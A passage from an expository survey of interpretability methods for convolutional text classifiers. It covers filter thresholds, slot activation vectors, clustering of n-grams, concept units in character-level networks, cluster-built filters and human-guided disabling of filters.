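But a feature is usually treated as a direction, not as a label for sorting tokens. When Yu and colleagues switched off the strongest feature directly in Gemma 3, the model's confidence on AG News changed by 0.197, slightly more than the 0.180 for vector quantization. They had to rebuild the model's vector from the remaining features, so some of that change may come from imperfect reconstruction.

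## Groups of phrases inside one convolutional filter

When researchers removed a cluster's average from a transformer's decision vector, they could not easily tell exactly what the model had lost. A text network with one layer of convolutional filters is easier to check, because each filter affects the prediction through a single number per text, and researchers can calculate how much each word contributed to that number.

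Jacovi and colleagues used such networks to argue that a single filter often detects several distinct families of closely related n-grams. This challenges the common view that each filter detects one family, such as "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems".

They trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets. MR has about 10,000 short movie reviews, Elec has 200,000 training and 25,000 test reviews of electronic products from Amazon, and Yelp has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. The networks had 10 or 50 filters, with widths of two, three and four words. Each word vector had 50 numbers and started as a GloVe vector, which training could change. A high score for a word may therefore come from changes in the filter's weights, the word's vector, or both.

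### Dropping the low scores

A filter passes on its highest score in every text, even if nothing in the text matches it well. In a favourable Elec review containing the words "very well made", a filter that counts towards "favourable" passed on a score of 5.78 for ". very well". A filter that counts towards "hostile" still passed on a score of 1.45, for the sequence of a padding marker, *my* and a placeholder for an unknown word.

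Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram accidental if it wins only because nothing else scored higher, and deliberate if its score is high by the filter's own standards. To tell them apart, they look for a threshold for each filter, using a measure called purity. A filter's output is never negative, so in a network with two classes it can only push towards the class for which it has the larger weight. Purity is the share of texts that the network assigns to that class, among the texts in which the filter's output $p$ reaches the threshold $t$:

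$$\mathrm{purity}(t)=\frac{\text{number of texts with } p\ge t \text{ and the filter's class as prediction}}{\text{number of texts with } p\ge t}$$

The method then uses the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a "favourable" filter outputs the values 1 to 8 for eight reviews, and the network classifies the reviews with values 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 as favourable. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 have purities of 5/8, 5/7 and 4/6, which are all too low. A threshold of 4 has a purity of 4/5, so the method uses it and treats the values 1, 2 and 3 as uninformative.

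To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues set every value below its filter's threshold to zero and left the others unchanged. On MR, this removed about 44% of the values that reach the classifier and slightly improved performance. The results on Elec were similar. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that taking the maximum leads the network to separate important signals from unimportant ones with a "latent (presumably soft)" threshold.

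The experiment shows that the network can work without many of its low values, but not that the original network ignores them, because the classifier multiplies every value by the same weight. In the example above, a value of 3.9 would have almost the same effect as a value of 4. A useful control would discard the lowest 44% of each filter's values without considering purity. If performance were just as good, the purity rule would add little to the observation that small values matter less.

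Purity also measures agreement with the network's prediction, and some agreement is built in because the filter helped produce that prediction. Jacovi and colleagues note that this agreement falls as the number of filters grows, since each filter then has less influence on the decision, so 0.75 may not suit other networks.

### One contribution per word

A filter for three words has 150 weights, one for each number in the joined vector of an n-gram. The score is the sum of 150 products. The first 50 products involve only the first word, the next 50 only the second word, and the last 50 only the third. Adding up each block separately gives

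$$\langle u,f\rangle=\langle w_1,f^{(1)}\rangle+\langle w_2,f^{(2)}\rangle+\langle w_3,f^{(3)}\rangle,$$

where $f^{(1)}$ is the part of the filter that meets the first word, and so on. Jacovi and colleagues call these parts slots. The slot activation vector is the list of the three terms before they are added:

$$\left(\langle w_1,f^{(1)}\rangle,\;\langle w_2,f^{(2)}\rangle,\;\langle w_3,f^{(3)}\rangle\right)$$

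For one Elec filter, "still working perfect" has the slot activation vector (1.58, 1.22, 3.62) and the score 6.42. The split is exact.

The vector records how much each word contributed, but almost nothing about what the word means. Each slot reduces the 50 numbers of a word vector to one, so unrelated words can get nearly the same score. In the third slot of this filter, *perfect* scores 3.62 and *cm* scores 3.61. An algorithm that clusters slot activation vectors would therefore treat "still working perfect" and "still working cm" as nearly identical, but this doesn't happen in practice because people don't write "still working cm". Much of the apparent meaning of the resulting groups thus depends on which word combinations occur in real text.

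### Natural and possible n-grams

Because each slot is scored separately, combining the best word for each slot gives the highest-scoring n-gram possible. For the same Elec filter, this is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 2.52 + 2.29 + 4.19 = 9.00. The best n-gram that occurs in the reviews is "still working perfect", which scores 6.42. Averaged over all filters in the Elec model, the best n-gram from the reviews scores 30% below the best possible one, and it almost never scores high in every slot.

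Jacovi and colleagues consider two explanations. A filter may respond to several kinds of phrase, each relying on different slots, or a slot may serve mainly to rule out certain words, so a good phrase doesn't need a high score there.

A gap of this size would appear even if neither explanation were true. Suppose that a vocabulary has 50,000 words and that every slot score is a random draw from the same bell curve around zero. The best word in a slot then scores about 4.2 standard deviations, so the best possible three-word n-gram scores about 12.7. But a text contains only a tiny fraction of the 125 trillion possible n-grams. If it contains ten million random ones, the best scores about 9.2, which is 28% lower. Real words and scores are less regular, so the close match with 30% is partly luck. Still, the gap is weak evidence for either hypothesis, and each needs separate evidence.

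Because of this gap, someone could push a filter far beyond its usual range by inserting a few odd words into a review, such as "saves delight invaluable". Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this could make the network misclassify a text, but they leave the attack for future work.

### The two groups in a Yelp filter

To look for several kinds of phrase in one filter, Jacovi and colleagues collected the natural n-grams that pass its threshold and clustered their slot activation vectors with mean shift. Their published example is a filter from the Yelp model. Mean shift divided its n-grams into a group with 83% of them and a group with 17%:

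| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 83% |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 83% |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 83% |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | 83% |
| *centroid* | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 | 83% |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 17% |
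| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 17% |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 17% |
| *centroid* | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 | 17% |

A group's centroid is its typical slot activation vector. Jacovi and colleagues describe the n-grams in the larger group as mainly a determiner or filler word, an intensifying adverb and a positive word. They say the smaller group contains n-grams that begin with phrases like *go wrong*. These phrases count as positive because Yelp reviewers mostly write that you can't or won't go wrong with something.

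The listed phrases in each group have an obvious feature in common, but it is less clear how well they represent the rest of the group. *Go* always scores 3.97 in the first slot and *wrong* always scores 4.12 in the second, so every "go wrong" n-gram lies at least 2.2 from the smaller group's centroid, whatever its third word. If the group contained only such n-grams, its centroid would start with 3.97 and 4.12. The group must therefore contain many phrases of another kind, which the table doesn't show because they score lower. The name "go wrong" describes the group's highest-scoring members better than its typical ones.

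The two groups differ in whether the score comes more from the third word or from the first. Jacovi and colleagues summarize the patterns as low-medium-high and high-high-low, but the second slots score nearly the same, at 1.97 for the larger group's "medium" and 2.17 for the smaller group's "high".

The published phrases also show no obvious gap between the two groups. "Overall very worth" is closer to "go wrong bringing" in the other group (a distance of 3.31) than to "was super intriguing" in its own (3.51). This can happen because mean shift groups points by density peak. The density may still drop sharply between the peaks, but a handful of extreme members isn't enough to show that.

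The result also depends on the bandwidth. Neither the paper nor the README file that Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg published with their code gives one. The code uses scikit-learn, a software library whose mean shift function estimates a bandwidth from the data if the user doesn't specify one. An automatic estimate would prevent anyone from adjusting the bandwidth until the groups look good, but it wouldn't show that the same two groups appear at other bandwidths.

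For filters of two or three words, the code can plot every n-gram as a point, with one axis per slot, which would let readers look for a gap themselves. The README says the cluster files "hopefully" contain a filter's semantic groups and warns that "clustering is not an exact science".

### Words that count against a phrase

The other explanation for the gap between natural and possible n-grams was that some slots rule out certain words. To find examples, Jacovi and colleagues take a high-scoring n-gram and search for n-grams that differ from it by one word but score below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams.

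In one Elec filter, "is surprisingly good" has the slot scores 2.30, 4.32 and 2.80, for a total of 9.42. Replacing *surprisingly* with *not* changes the middle score to −3.40:

$$2.30-3.40+2.80=1.70$$

"Is not good" therefore fails. A replacement can make a phrase fail in two ways. It may only remove a high-scoring word, which leaves the total too low, or it may also add a word whose negative score brings the total below the threshold. Jacovi and colleagues separate these cases by leaving out the negative score and checking whether the remaining scores would have passed. For "is not good", the remaining scores add up to 5.10. The filter's threshold must be above 4.66, the score of another rejected phrase, "not very satisfied". *Not* was therefore decisive in "is not good" only if the threshold is between 4.66 and 5.10. "'m not pleased" is a much clearer case, because it scores 4.24 with *not*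 and would score 7.64 without it.

A search like this would find some negative n-grams even in a filter with random weights, since every slot gives some words low scores. The particular words are better evidence. *Not* scores −2.60 in the first slot, −3.40 in the second and −2.49 in the third. Each slot has its own weights, so all three scores are unlikely to be this low by accident. *Satisfied* scores 5.09 in the third slot, while *dissatisfied* scores −1.90 and *disappointed* −1.87. Opposites tend to be close together in vectors trained on ordinary text, but here the trained filter and vectors together give these opposites scores almost seven points apart.

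The filter's second slot seems to respond to how favourable the wording is, not just to negation. In that slot, *only* scores −2.82, well below *no* at −1.88, and *probably* scores −1.66. A reviewer who calls a product "only good" or "probably good" isn't negating anything, but doesn't sound enthusiastic either.

Negative n-grams are more directly connected to the prediction than the clusters are. Replacing *surprisingly* with *not* lowers the n-gram's score by 7.72, and if no other n-gram in the review takes its place as the maximum, the classifier receives a smaller number. This effect doesn't depend on where an algorithm draws cluster boundaries or on a choice of bandwidth.

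But the filter can detect a negation only if the negation falls inside its window. In "you can't go wrong when you order the soup", the window "go wrong when" leaves out *can't* and scores 7.69. The same three words would score 7.69 in "things go wrong when it gets busy", which is a complaint. The filter has learned that *go wrong* is usually positive on Yelp, so the complaint would count as positive too unless another filter compensated. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) instead applies filters to contextual vectors from BERT. The vector for *wrong* can then depend on whether *can't* came before it, so the same phrase no longer has a fixed score.

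### What reaches the classifier

The groups describe how a phrase gets its score, but the rest of the network receives only the score. "Was super intriguing" scores 10.01 and "go wrong bringing" scores 9.90. If the classifier gives this filter a weight of 0.4, the phrases contribute 4.00 and 3.96 to the same class. These numbers don't distinguish a review that praised something with an intensifier from one that said you can't go wrong.

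The same holds for typical members. The three slot scores add up to 5.51 for the larger group's centroid and 5.16 for the smaller group's. The patterns the clustering algorithm used to separate the groups almost entirely cancel out in the sum.

Jacovi and colleagues argue for thresholds because the classifier receives only scores. This also limits what one can conclude from the clusters. One filter responds to different kinds of phrase, so in that sense it detects several classes, but its score doesn't indicate which class it detected. Phrases from different groups can produce the same score, and in this filter the classifier treats them all as signs that the review is probably favourable.

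The network as a whole might still distinguish the groups, since another filter may respond to "go wrong" but not to "was super intriguing". The slot activation vectors of a single filter can't show whether the network does this, so one would have to compare the groups' scores across all the filters.

A filter might pass on the distinction between its groups if their totals clearly differed, but studies of neurons in language models disagree on how often that happens. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes neurons whose groups of tokens differ little in average activation and overlap across the neuron's range, although the tokens become more alike at the highest activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) used texts from 14 classes to examine seven GPT-2 neurons that respond to several concepts. Most had distinct averages for different concepts, with limited overlap, but at least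 one other neuron had completely overlapping activations. The Yelp filter resembles the overlapping cases, even at the top of its range. Its five highest-scoring published phrases, all scoring between 9.74 and 10.01, include phrases from both groups.

This kind of network could make little use of different totals anyway. The classifier multiplies a filter's score by one weight per class, so a score of 10 always counts twice as much as a score of 5, in the same direction. It can't treat scores around 5 as one category and scores around 10 as another. GPT-2 has further nonlinear layers, so a later neuron could in principle respond to a particular range of values.

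### Groups that a threshold can create

Part of the pattern in the Yelp filter may come from selecting n-grams by their total score. For example, a filter might have two slots, in each of which a random 1% of words score 5 and the rest score 0. If the slots are filled independently, then out of 10,000 n-grams, about 99 have a high-scoring word only in the first slot, 99 only in the second, and one in both. A threshold of 4 keeps these 199 and discards the rest.

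Any sensible clustering algorithm will now find two widely separated groups, one around (5, 0) and one around (0, 5). Their activation patterns differ, but both total 5. Training did not produce these groups, and the words within each have nothing in common. The groups appear because an n-gram needs a high score in one slot to pass and seldom has high scores in both.

The threshold also helps explain why the totals of the two Yelp centroids are so close. High totals are rarer than moderate ones, so most n-grams that pass a threshold exceed it only slightly. Typical members of any two groups will therefore have similar totals, a little above the threshold.

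A suitable null model would have to include the threshold. One could keep the trained filter but shuffle each slot's scores among the n-grams, so that a first word's score is no longer paired with the scores of the second and third words that follow it. One could then apply the same threshold and clustering, and compare the resulting groups with the real ones. If the shuffled n-grams also split into a group that relies on the first slot and one that relies on the third, we could learn little from the number of groups about how the trained filter handles real phrases.

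Jacovi and colleagues report no such comparison for their clusters, nor ratings by people who didn't know how the groups arose. They write that filters often detect several families, but they don't say how many of their filters do or how many groups a filter typically has, so one example shows only that it is possible.

The example does refute the strict version of the view they set out to challenge. "Am so grateful" and "go wrong pairing" share no words and get most of their scores from different positions, yet both pass the threshold of the same filter. This can be seen without clustering, but clustering adds a convenient summary. Someone who reads a few n-grams from each group is more likely to notice a kind of phrase that may be missing from the filter's ten best n-grams.

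### Separating the groups in newer models

Finding rare kinds of input is also the main benefit of clustering that Foote (2024) shows for GPT-2 small in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*. Like a filter, a neuron in that model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Foote clusters the full list of products instead of adding them up in blocks first. For a text filter, this would keep all 150 products of a three-word n-gram, so *perfect* and *cm* could look different even though their sums are nearly equal.

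For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 pieces of text that produced at least 75% of its highest known activation. He merged them into groups by cosine distance, stopping at a fixed limit of 0.5. One neuron's examples formed six groups. Another neuron had a main group and a rare one, and examples of the main kind outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1. A person reading a short list of examples would probably have concluded that this neuron responds to only one thing.

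For comparison, Foote also clustered the neuron's inputs without multiplying them by the weights. With the weights, the typical distance within a group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The weights reduce the influence of information that the neuron barely responds to, so the groups are more closely tied to this neuron. Each group is still a way of activating the neuron, because the neuron outputs only the sum of its weighted inputs.

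In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) also build the groups into the network. They worked mainly with vision models. Like Foote, they cluster the separate contributions to a unit's activation, but with a different algorithm. They then replace the unit with one subunit per group and divide the original weights among the subunits. If an input matters clearly more to one group than to the others, its weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

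Dividing the Yelp filter by slot gives a simple illustration. One subunit, for the larger group, would get the third slot and half of the second. The other, for the smaller group, would get the first slot and the remaining half of the second. "Was super intriguing" then scores 5.84 + 1.58 = 7.42 on the first subunit and 1.01 + 1.58 = 2.59 on the other. "Go wrong when" scores 1.66 and 6.03. Each phrase's two scores add up to its original score, 10.01 or 7.69. The subunit scores distinguish the two phrases, while the rest of the network receives the same sum as before.

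Because the sums are exact, the split used by Bağcı and colleagues does not reduce accuracy. In the vision model DINOv2, classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while the sparse autoencoders and other approximate methods in the comparison mostly lowered it, by up to about seven percentage points. The split also made the inputs that most strongly activate a unit much more alike, raising the coherence score from 36.2 to 64.9.

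The subunits also let one test a single group's contribution by suppressing it and leaving the others in place, which slot activation vectors alone don't allow. Bağcı and colleagues did this in an image captioning model. To remove a concept such as cake, they found the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to "Is there a cake in the image?" and lowered their activations. At several levels of success in removing the concept, the captions kept more of the other objects than they did after interventions on the original units or on sparse autoencoder features.

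In a text filter, the corresponding experiment would suppress the subunit for "go wrong" and count how many predictions change, both for reviews that contain the phrase and for comparable reviews that don't. This could show how much the network relies on that subunit. The distinction between the groups still wouldn't be part of the original computation, because the unmodified network adds the two contributions together before any later step can use them separately.

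## What filters share, and filters built from clusters

The "go wrong" group belongs to a single filter, but a network can have hundreds. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) looked at which words many filters in deep convolutional networks respond to, and whether words with similar meanings tend to activate the same filters.

These networks read a text character by character and receive no word vectors, so any grouping of related words has to come from training or from spelling. Three networks classified news stories, encyclopedia entries or Yelp reviews, and had four blocks of layers with 64 to 512 units, where a unit is one filter together with its activations at every position in the text. Four others translated English into German, French or Czech, and had 15 layers with 1,024 units each.

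### Which words activate a unit

To find out what a unit responds to, Na and colleagues ran every training sentence through the network, averaged the unit's activation over all positions, and kept the ten sentences with the highest averages. They broke these sentences into candidate concepts. The candidates from "John hit the balls" are the whole sentence, the phrases "hit the balls" and "the balls", the single words, and parts of words such as *ball* and *s*. They repeated each candidate to fill the length of an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and measured the unit's activation for that text. The three candidates with the highest activations became the unit's concepts.

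The repetition prevents long phrases from scoring higher merely because they contain more text. Na and colleagues tried several other measures, but all favoured long phrases. One was to replace a candidate with meaningless characters and measure how far the activation fell. This makes "hit the ball" look more important than "hit", because removing the phrase also removes the word.

One unit had the concepts *legal*, *law* and *legislative*. In the last layer of a translation network, one unit had *what*, *who* and *where*, and another had *sure*, *know* and *aware*. A unit in the first layer of a classifier had *1999*, *1969* and *1992*. All four groups are easy to name, but in three of them the words also have similar spelling. *Legal* and *legislative* both begin with *leg*, the question words begin with *wh*, and the years consist almost entirely of ones and nines. *Sure*, *know* and *aware*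 have little spelling in common, so that unit is the best evidence of the four that a character-level network groups words by meaning.

Na and colleagues measured how strongly a unit prefers its concepts with a score called selectivity:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s)-\min_s a_u(s)}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's average activation on training sentence $s$, $\mu_+$ is its average on texts with the concepts, and $\mu_-$ is its average on training sentences without them. Suppose a unit's activations range from 0 to 10 and average 2 on sentences without its concepts. The selectivity is 0.1 if they average 3 on sentences that contain a concept, and 0.7 if they average 9 on texts that repeat a concept.

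In every dataset, selectivity was highest for the repeated texts, lower for ordinary sentences containing a concept, and near zero for random sentences. The high selectivity for repeated texts is unsurprising, because the method chose the concepts for their high activations on those same texts. The ordinary sentences are a better test, but they include the ten that supplied the candidate concepts, so new sentences not used to choose the concepts would be better still.

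### What "over 90% interpretable" measures

More than 90% of the units were interpretable in all layers and on all datasets, according to Na and colleagues. This figure doesn't come from people reading the units. A unit counts as interpretable if at least one of its repeated candidates activates it more than every training sentence does:

$$\max_i a_u(r_i)>\max_s a_u(s)$$

Here $r_i$ is the text that repeats candidate $i$. Many units would pass this test whatever they responded to. Suppose each word contributes a fixed amount and the unit's activation is the average of these contributions. If the four words of the best training sentence contribute 4, 1, 7 and 0, the sentence scores 3, but repeating its third word scores 7. Repeating the word that contributes most always beats the sentence unless all the words contribute equally, so almost any unit would count as interpretable, even one with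 random weights.

Real units are more complicated, since they respond to combinations of characters and the later layers aren't simple averages. That may be why some units fail. But a unit that fails can still be readable. One published failure responds to sentences with many commas, a pattern readers can see at once. It failed because the list of candidates included only words, phrases and parts of words.

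Filters are harder to interpret when read directly. Google's language model lm_1b applies 4,096 filters to the characters of each word, half of them seven characters wide. A few are easy to describe. One responds to the letter *k*, another to years, and a third to words that start with a capital letter. But for most filters, even the highest-scoring words have little in common that a reader could name. The weights often don't help, because training doesn't penalize a filter for high weights on character sequences that never occur. In one filter the strongest weights spell "wFQl", while the words it matches include *overwhelming*, *when*, *whole* and *world*.

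The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The lm_1b filters see a few characters of a single word, while units in deeper layers can combine information from a longer stretch of text. But the 90% figure is no reason to expect people could name what 90% of a network's filters detect.

### Concepts that share units

Some concepts appeared in many units' lists and others in few or none. In the last layer of the news classifier, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training text, so a linear relationship accounts for about 54% of the variation (0.732²). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because a frequent word has more chances to occur in a unit's top ten sentences and become a candidate.

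The number of units also had a correlation of 0.492 with the concept's effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. To estimate this effect, Na and colleagues replaced the concept with meaningless characters and averaged the change in loss over all training sentences. (Their formula subtracts the new loss from the old one, which would give important concepts negative values. Their text treats large positive values as important, so the printed order is probably a slip.)

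This second correlation is related to the first. The loss doesn't change on sentences without the concept, so the average effect is the share of sentences that contain the concept times its average effect in those sentences. A word that occurs in 10% of sentences and raises the loss by 0.1 each time has the same overall effect as a word that occurs in 1% and raises it by 1. Frequency alone could produce some of the correlation with loss. Comparing concepts of similar frequency would help separate the influence of frequency from that of the effect per sentence.

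To see whether related concepts share units, Na and colleagues drew heat maps for the 30 concepts with the most units in each network's last layer. They ordered the concepts by agglomerative clustering of their vectors, so similar concepts are next to each other on both axes. Each cell shows how many units have both the row's and the column's concept on their lists. If similar concepts share units, bright blocks appear along the diagonal.

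The blocks were clearer in the classifiers than in the translators, especially in the news and encyclopedia classifiers. Na and colleagues suggest that a classifier benefits from treating similar words alike because they usually point to the same class, while a translator has to turn them into different words. This is plausible, but the classifiers and translators also differed in architecture, depth, number of units and training text. Training one architecture on the same sentences for both tasks would test the explanation more directly.

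The word vectors used for the heat maps came from fastText, which represents a word by adding up vectors for the short character sequences it contains. *Legal* and *legislative* both include the vector for *leg*. Suppose two words have ten sequences each, and the vectors for different sequences have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the words share no sequences, they are $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$ apart. If they share four, the distance falls to $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.5$, regardless of what the words mean.

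The networks process characters too. A unit may respond to *legal* and *legislative* because both contain *leg*, and fastText places the two words close together for the same reason. The resulting block in the heat map looks like shared meaning but could be entirely due to spelling. The same design lets fastText provide vectors for parts of words, which is why Na and colleagues chose it.

A related test is less vulnerable to this problem. Na and colleagues measured the average distance between concepts on the same unit's list and found that it tended to shrink in deeper layers. This held for fastText, GloVe, and ConceptNet vectors, which draw on a graph of general knowledge. GloVe stores a separate vector for each whole word, so shared spelling doesn't automatically bring two words closer.

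Phrases may still explain part of the trend. At least for the heat maps, a phrase's vector was the average of its words' vectors, and averages tend to lie closer together than single vectors do. If the words are unrelated, the average squared distance between three-word phrases is a third of that between single words. The lowest layers had fewer phrases among their concepts than later layers, so distances could shrink with depth because the concepts get longer.

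### Building a filter from a cluster

One can form readable groups first and build filters from them, instead of searching trained filters for groups. Lakshmana, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Semantically Coherent and Reusable Kernels in Convolution Neural Nets*, did this for the kind of network that Kim described. They were dissatisfied with ordinary filters because the n-grams that best matched a filter often had little in common. One filter's best matches included both "as the worst and only" and "of the best rock documentaries".

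They first ran k-means on n-grams represented by word2vec vectors, but the clusters mixed praise with criticism because words with opposite meanings had similar vectors. The cosine similarity was 0.71 for *good* and *bad*, 0.72 for *attractive* and *unattractive*, 0.68 for *able* and *unable*, and 0.58 for *worst* and *best*.

They therefore added information from SentiWordNet, a lexicon that gives each sense of a word a positive and a negative score. They took the highest value of each score over a word's senses and gave the sentiment distance ten times the weight of the word2vec distance:

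$$d=d_{\text{word2vec}}+10\,d_{\text{SentiWordNet}}$$

If the word2vec vectors of *good* and *bad* both have length 1, a cosine of 0.71 puts them 0.76 apart. If the lexicon gave *good* the scores (0.8, 0) and *bad* the scores (0, 0.8), their sentiment distance would be 1.13, which would add 11.3 to the total after weighting. Sentiment would therefore largely determine the clusters.

The position of the sentiment word matters as much as whether it is positive or negative, because an n-gram has separate scores for each word. With made-up scores again, "enjoy this film" has a score of 0.8 in the first position, and "really enjoy it" has the same score in the second. Their sentiment distance is 1.13, the same as between "enjoy this film" and "hate this film". This fits the way filters score each position separately, but it means that clusters don't simply group phrases with the same meaning.

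Lakshmana and colleagues made 100 clusters for each of three n-gram lengths and built one filter from each cluster. If $p_l$ is the joined vector of n-gram $l$ and $C_j$ is the cluster, the filter is

$$v_j=\sum_{l\in C_j} z_l\,p_l.$$

The model learns the weights $z_l$ together with the final classifier. The top n-grams for one of the resulting filters include "enjoy the film", "liked this film" and "appreciate the film". A less successful filter has "sincere grief and", "self important and" and "romantic problems of".

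A filter built from a readable cluster may not be readable itself, because the weights can move it far from the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains two nearly identical vectors, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$. With weights of −10 and 10, the filter is $(0,1)$, and the two vectors score only 0 and 0.1. The training objective penalizes large weights, but only slightly. Each cluster had several hundred n-grams on average, so training had a lot of freedom in combining them.

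The accuracies (in percent) show how important these weights are:

| Model | MR | IMDB | SUBJ | SST-1 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters, weighted average of word vectors | 77.97 | 88.39 | 91.55 | 44.34 | 82.98 |
| Each filter is the plain average of its cluster | 61.67 | 58.02 | 70.65 | 32.21 | 61.89 |
| Each filter is a trained weighting of its cluster | 78.65 | 88.76 | 91.95 | 45.97 | 83.25 |
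| The same, with 25% more filters trained freely | 80.02 | 90.16 | 92.68 | 46.11 | 84.29 |
| Ordinary filters | 81.0 | 90.85 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 86.8 |

The task in SUBJ is to classify sentences as subjective or objective. SST-1 has five grades for film reviews, and the other datasets have two, positive and negative. Filters that are simply the averages of their clusters perform badly. Training the weights adds 17 percentage points on MR and 31 on IMDB, so these filters owe most of their usefulness to the weighting rather than the cluster.

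Cluster-based filters score between 1.05 and 3.55 points lower than ordinary filters on four datasets and 0.47 points higher on SST-1. Lakshmana and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for readable filters. But the model in the first row of the table, which has no filters and takes a weighted average of the word vectors, comes within 0.7 points of the cluster-based filters on every dataset except SST-1. It is also easy to read, because each word has a single weight.

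### A coherence score that repeats the clustering rule

Lakshmana and colleagues gave each filter a coherence score as evidence that their cluster-based filters are more readable. They took the 50 n-grams that scored highest on a filter, averaged the distances between all pairs, scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracted it from 1. On MR, 48% of the cluster-based filters had coherence scores above 0.6, compared with 7% of ordinary filters.

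This score uses the same distance that formed the clusters, including the tenfold weight on sentiment. K-means grouped n-grams that were close by this distance, and each cluster-based filter combined n-grams from one cluster, which gave these filters an advantage over ordinary ones. If n-grams with the same number of letters had counted as close, the score would probably still have favoured the filters built from clusters, even though readers would have found them meaningless.

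Lakshmana and colleagues also chose the weights in the distance by looking at the clusters and judging their quality, so the score does reflect some human judgement. But they knew how the clusters had arisen and wanted them to look coherent. The score can show that training hasn't pulled the filters completely away from their clusters. Showing that the filters are more readable would require ratings from people who don't know which filters are which, or at least a distance that wasn't used in the clustering.

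Lakshmana and colleagues also expected coherent filters to be easy to reuse on similar tasks. They took filters trained on IMDB and retrained only the final classifier on MR. The cluster-based filters reached 73.78% and the ordinary ones 77.72%. Reuse cut training time on SST-1 from almost two hours to two minutes, but ordinary filters transferred better on all four datasets tested.

### Letting people switch filters off

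In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to read the filters. They trained small convolutional networks with 30 filters each and made a word cloud for every filter from the n-grams that scored highest on it in each training text. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud. The researchers then switched off some filters, left the others unchanged, and retrained the final classifier on the original data.

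In the first experiment, one task was to classify Yelp reviews, and the workers rated whether each cloud suggested a positive or a negative review. A filter got a high rating if the workers' answers agreed with the way the network used it. A cloud full of praise would get a low rating if the network treated the filter as evidence of a hostile review. The other task was to sort Amazon reviews into four product categories. The experimenters ranked the filters and disabled them in groups of ten, with these effects on the macro F1 score, a measure of performance that ranges from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight:

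| Filters disabled | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten middle-rated | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Removing the ten best-rated filters hurt performance most on both tasks, with the other groups of ten serving as controls. This is fairly good evidence that people's readings of the filters relate to what the filters contribute. The small gain from removing the worst-rated Yelp filters is less certain, because results varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

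The combinations show why a small drop in score doesn't prove that a filter is useless. On Amazon, removing the worst-rated filters lowered the score by only 0.008, but removing them after the best-rated ones were already gone lowered it by a further 0.075. The worst-rated filters must contain useful information that the best-rated ones usually duplicate. Because retraining the classifier helps the remaining filters replace the missing ones, the experiment measures how replaceable the filters are. Measuring how much the original network relied on a filter would require disabling it without retraining.

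The best-rated features also weren't the most useful in another kind of network, the bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions. On Yelp, removing its ten best-rated features lowered the score only from 0.799 to 0.798, while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds didn't represent those features accurately.

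Further experiments tested whether people can remove unwanted behaviour. One network classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and it made different errors for men and women. Workers labelled each filter's word cloud *surgeon*, *nurse* or *either*, and were told not to use gendered words as clues. The experimenters disabled every filter for which the majority's answer differed from the network's, about 11 out of 30. A measure of how far the false positive rates for men and women differ from the overall rate fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. The macro F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

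The same procedure made the bias worse in a network for detecting abusive language, raising the false positive measure from 0.232 to 0.303. Many filters responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers correctly judged these clouds relevant to abuse, so the filters stayed. When one annotator instead disabled every filter whose cloud involved gendered words (18 on average), the false positive measure fell to 0.205, but the macro F1 score dropped from 0.783 to 0.743.

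In this case people could read the filters well enough, but they couldn't keep the abusive part and discard the gendered part. Jacovi and colleagues had described filters that detect several families of phrases, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises if only some of those families are harmful.

The clearest practical benefit came from a network that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It had learned to associate the names of individual posters, such as *Keith* and *Schneider*, with atheism. Disabling about 14 filters lowered the macro F1 score on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on religious and atheist websites from 0.731 to 0.799. This would be expected if the network had relied on names that don't occur on those websites. The experiment didn't include a run with 14 randomly chosen filters disabled, so it doesn't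 show how much of the improvement depended on people's choices.

### Pattern detectors in transformers

Transformers contain a close relative of the text filter. Between their attention layers, which move information from one position to another, are feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, apart from some constants, as

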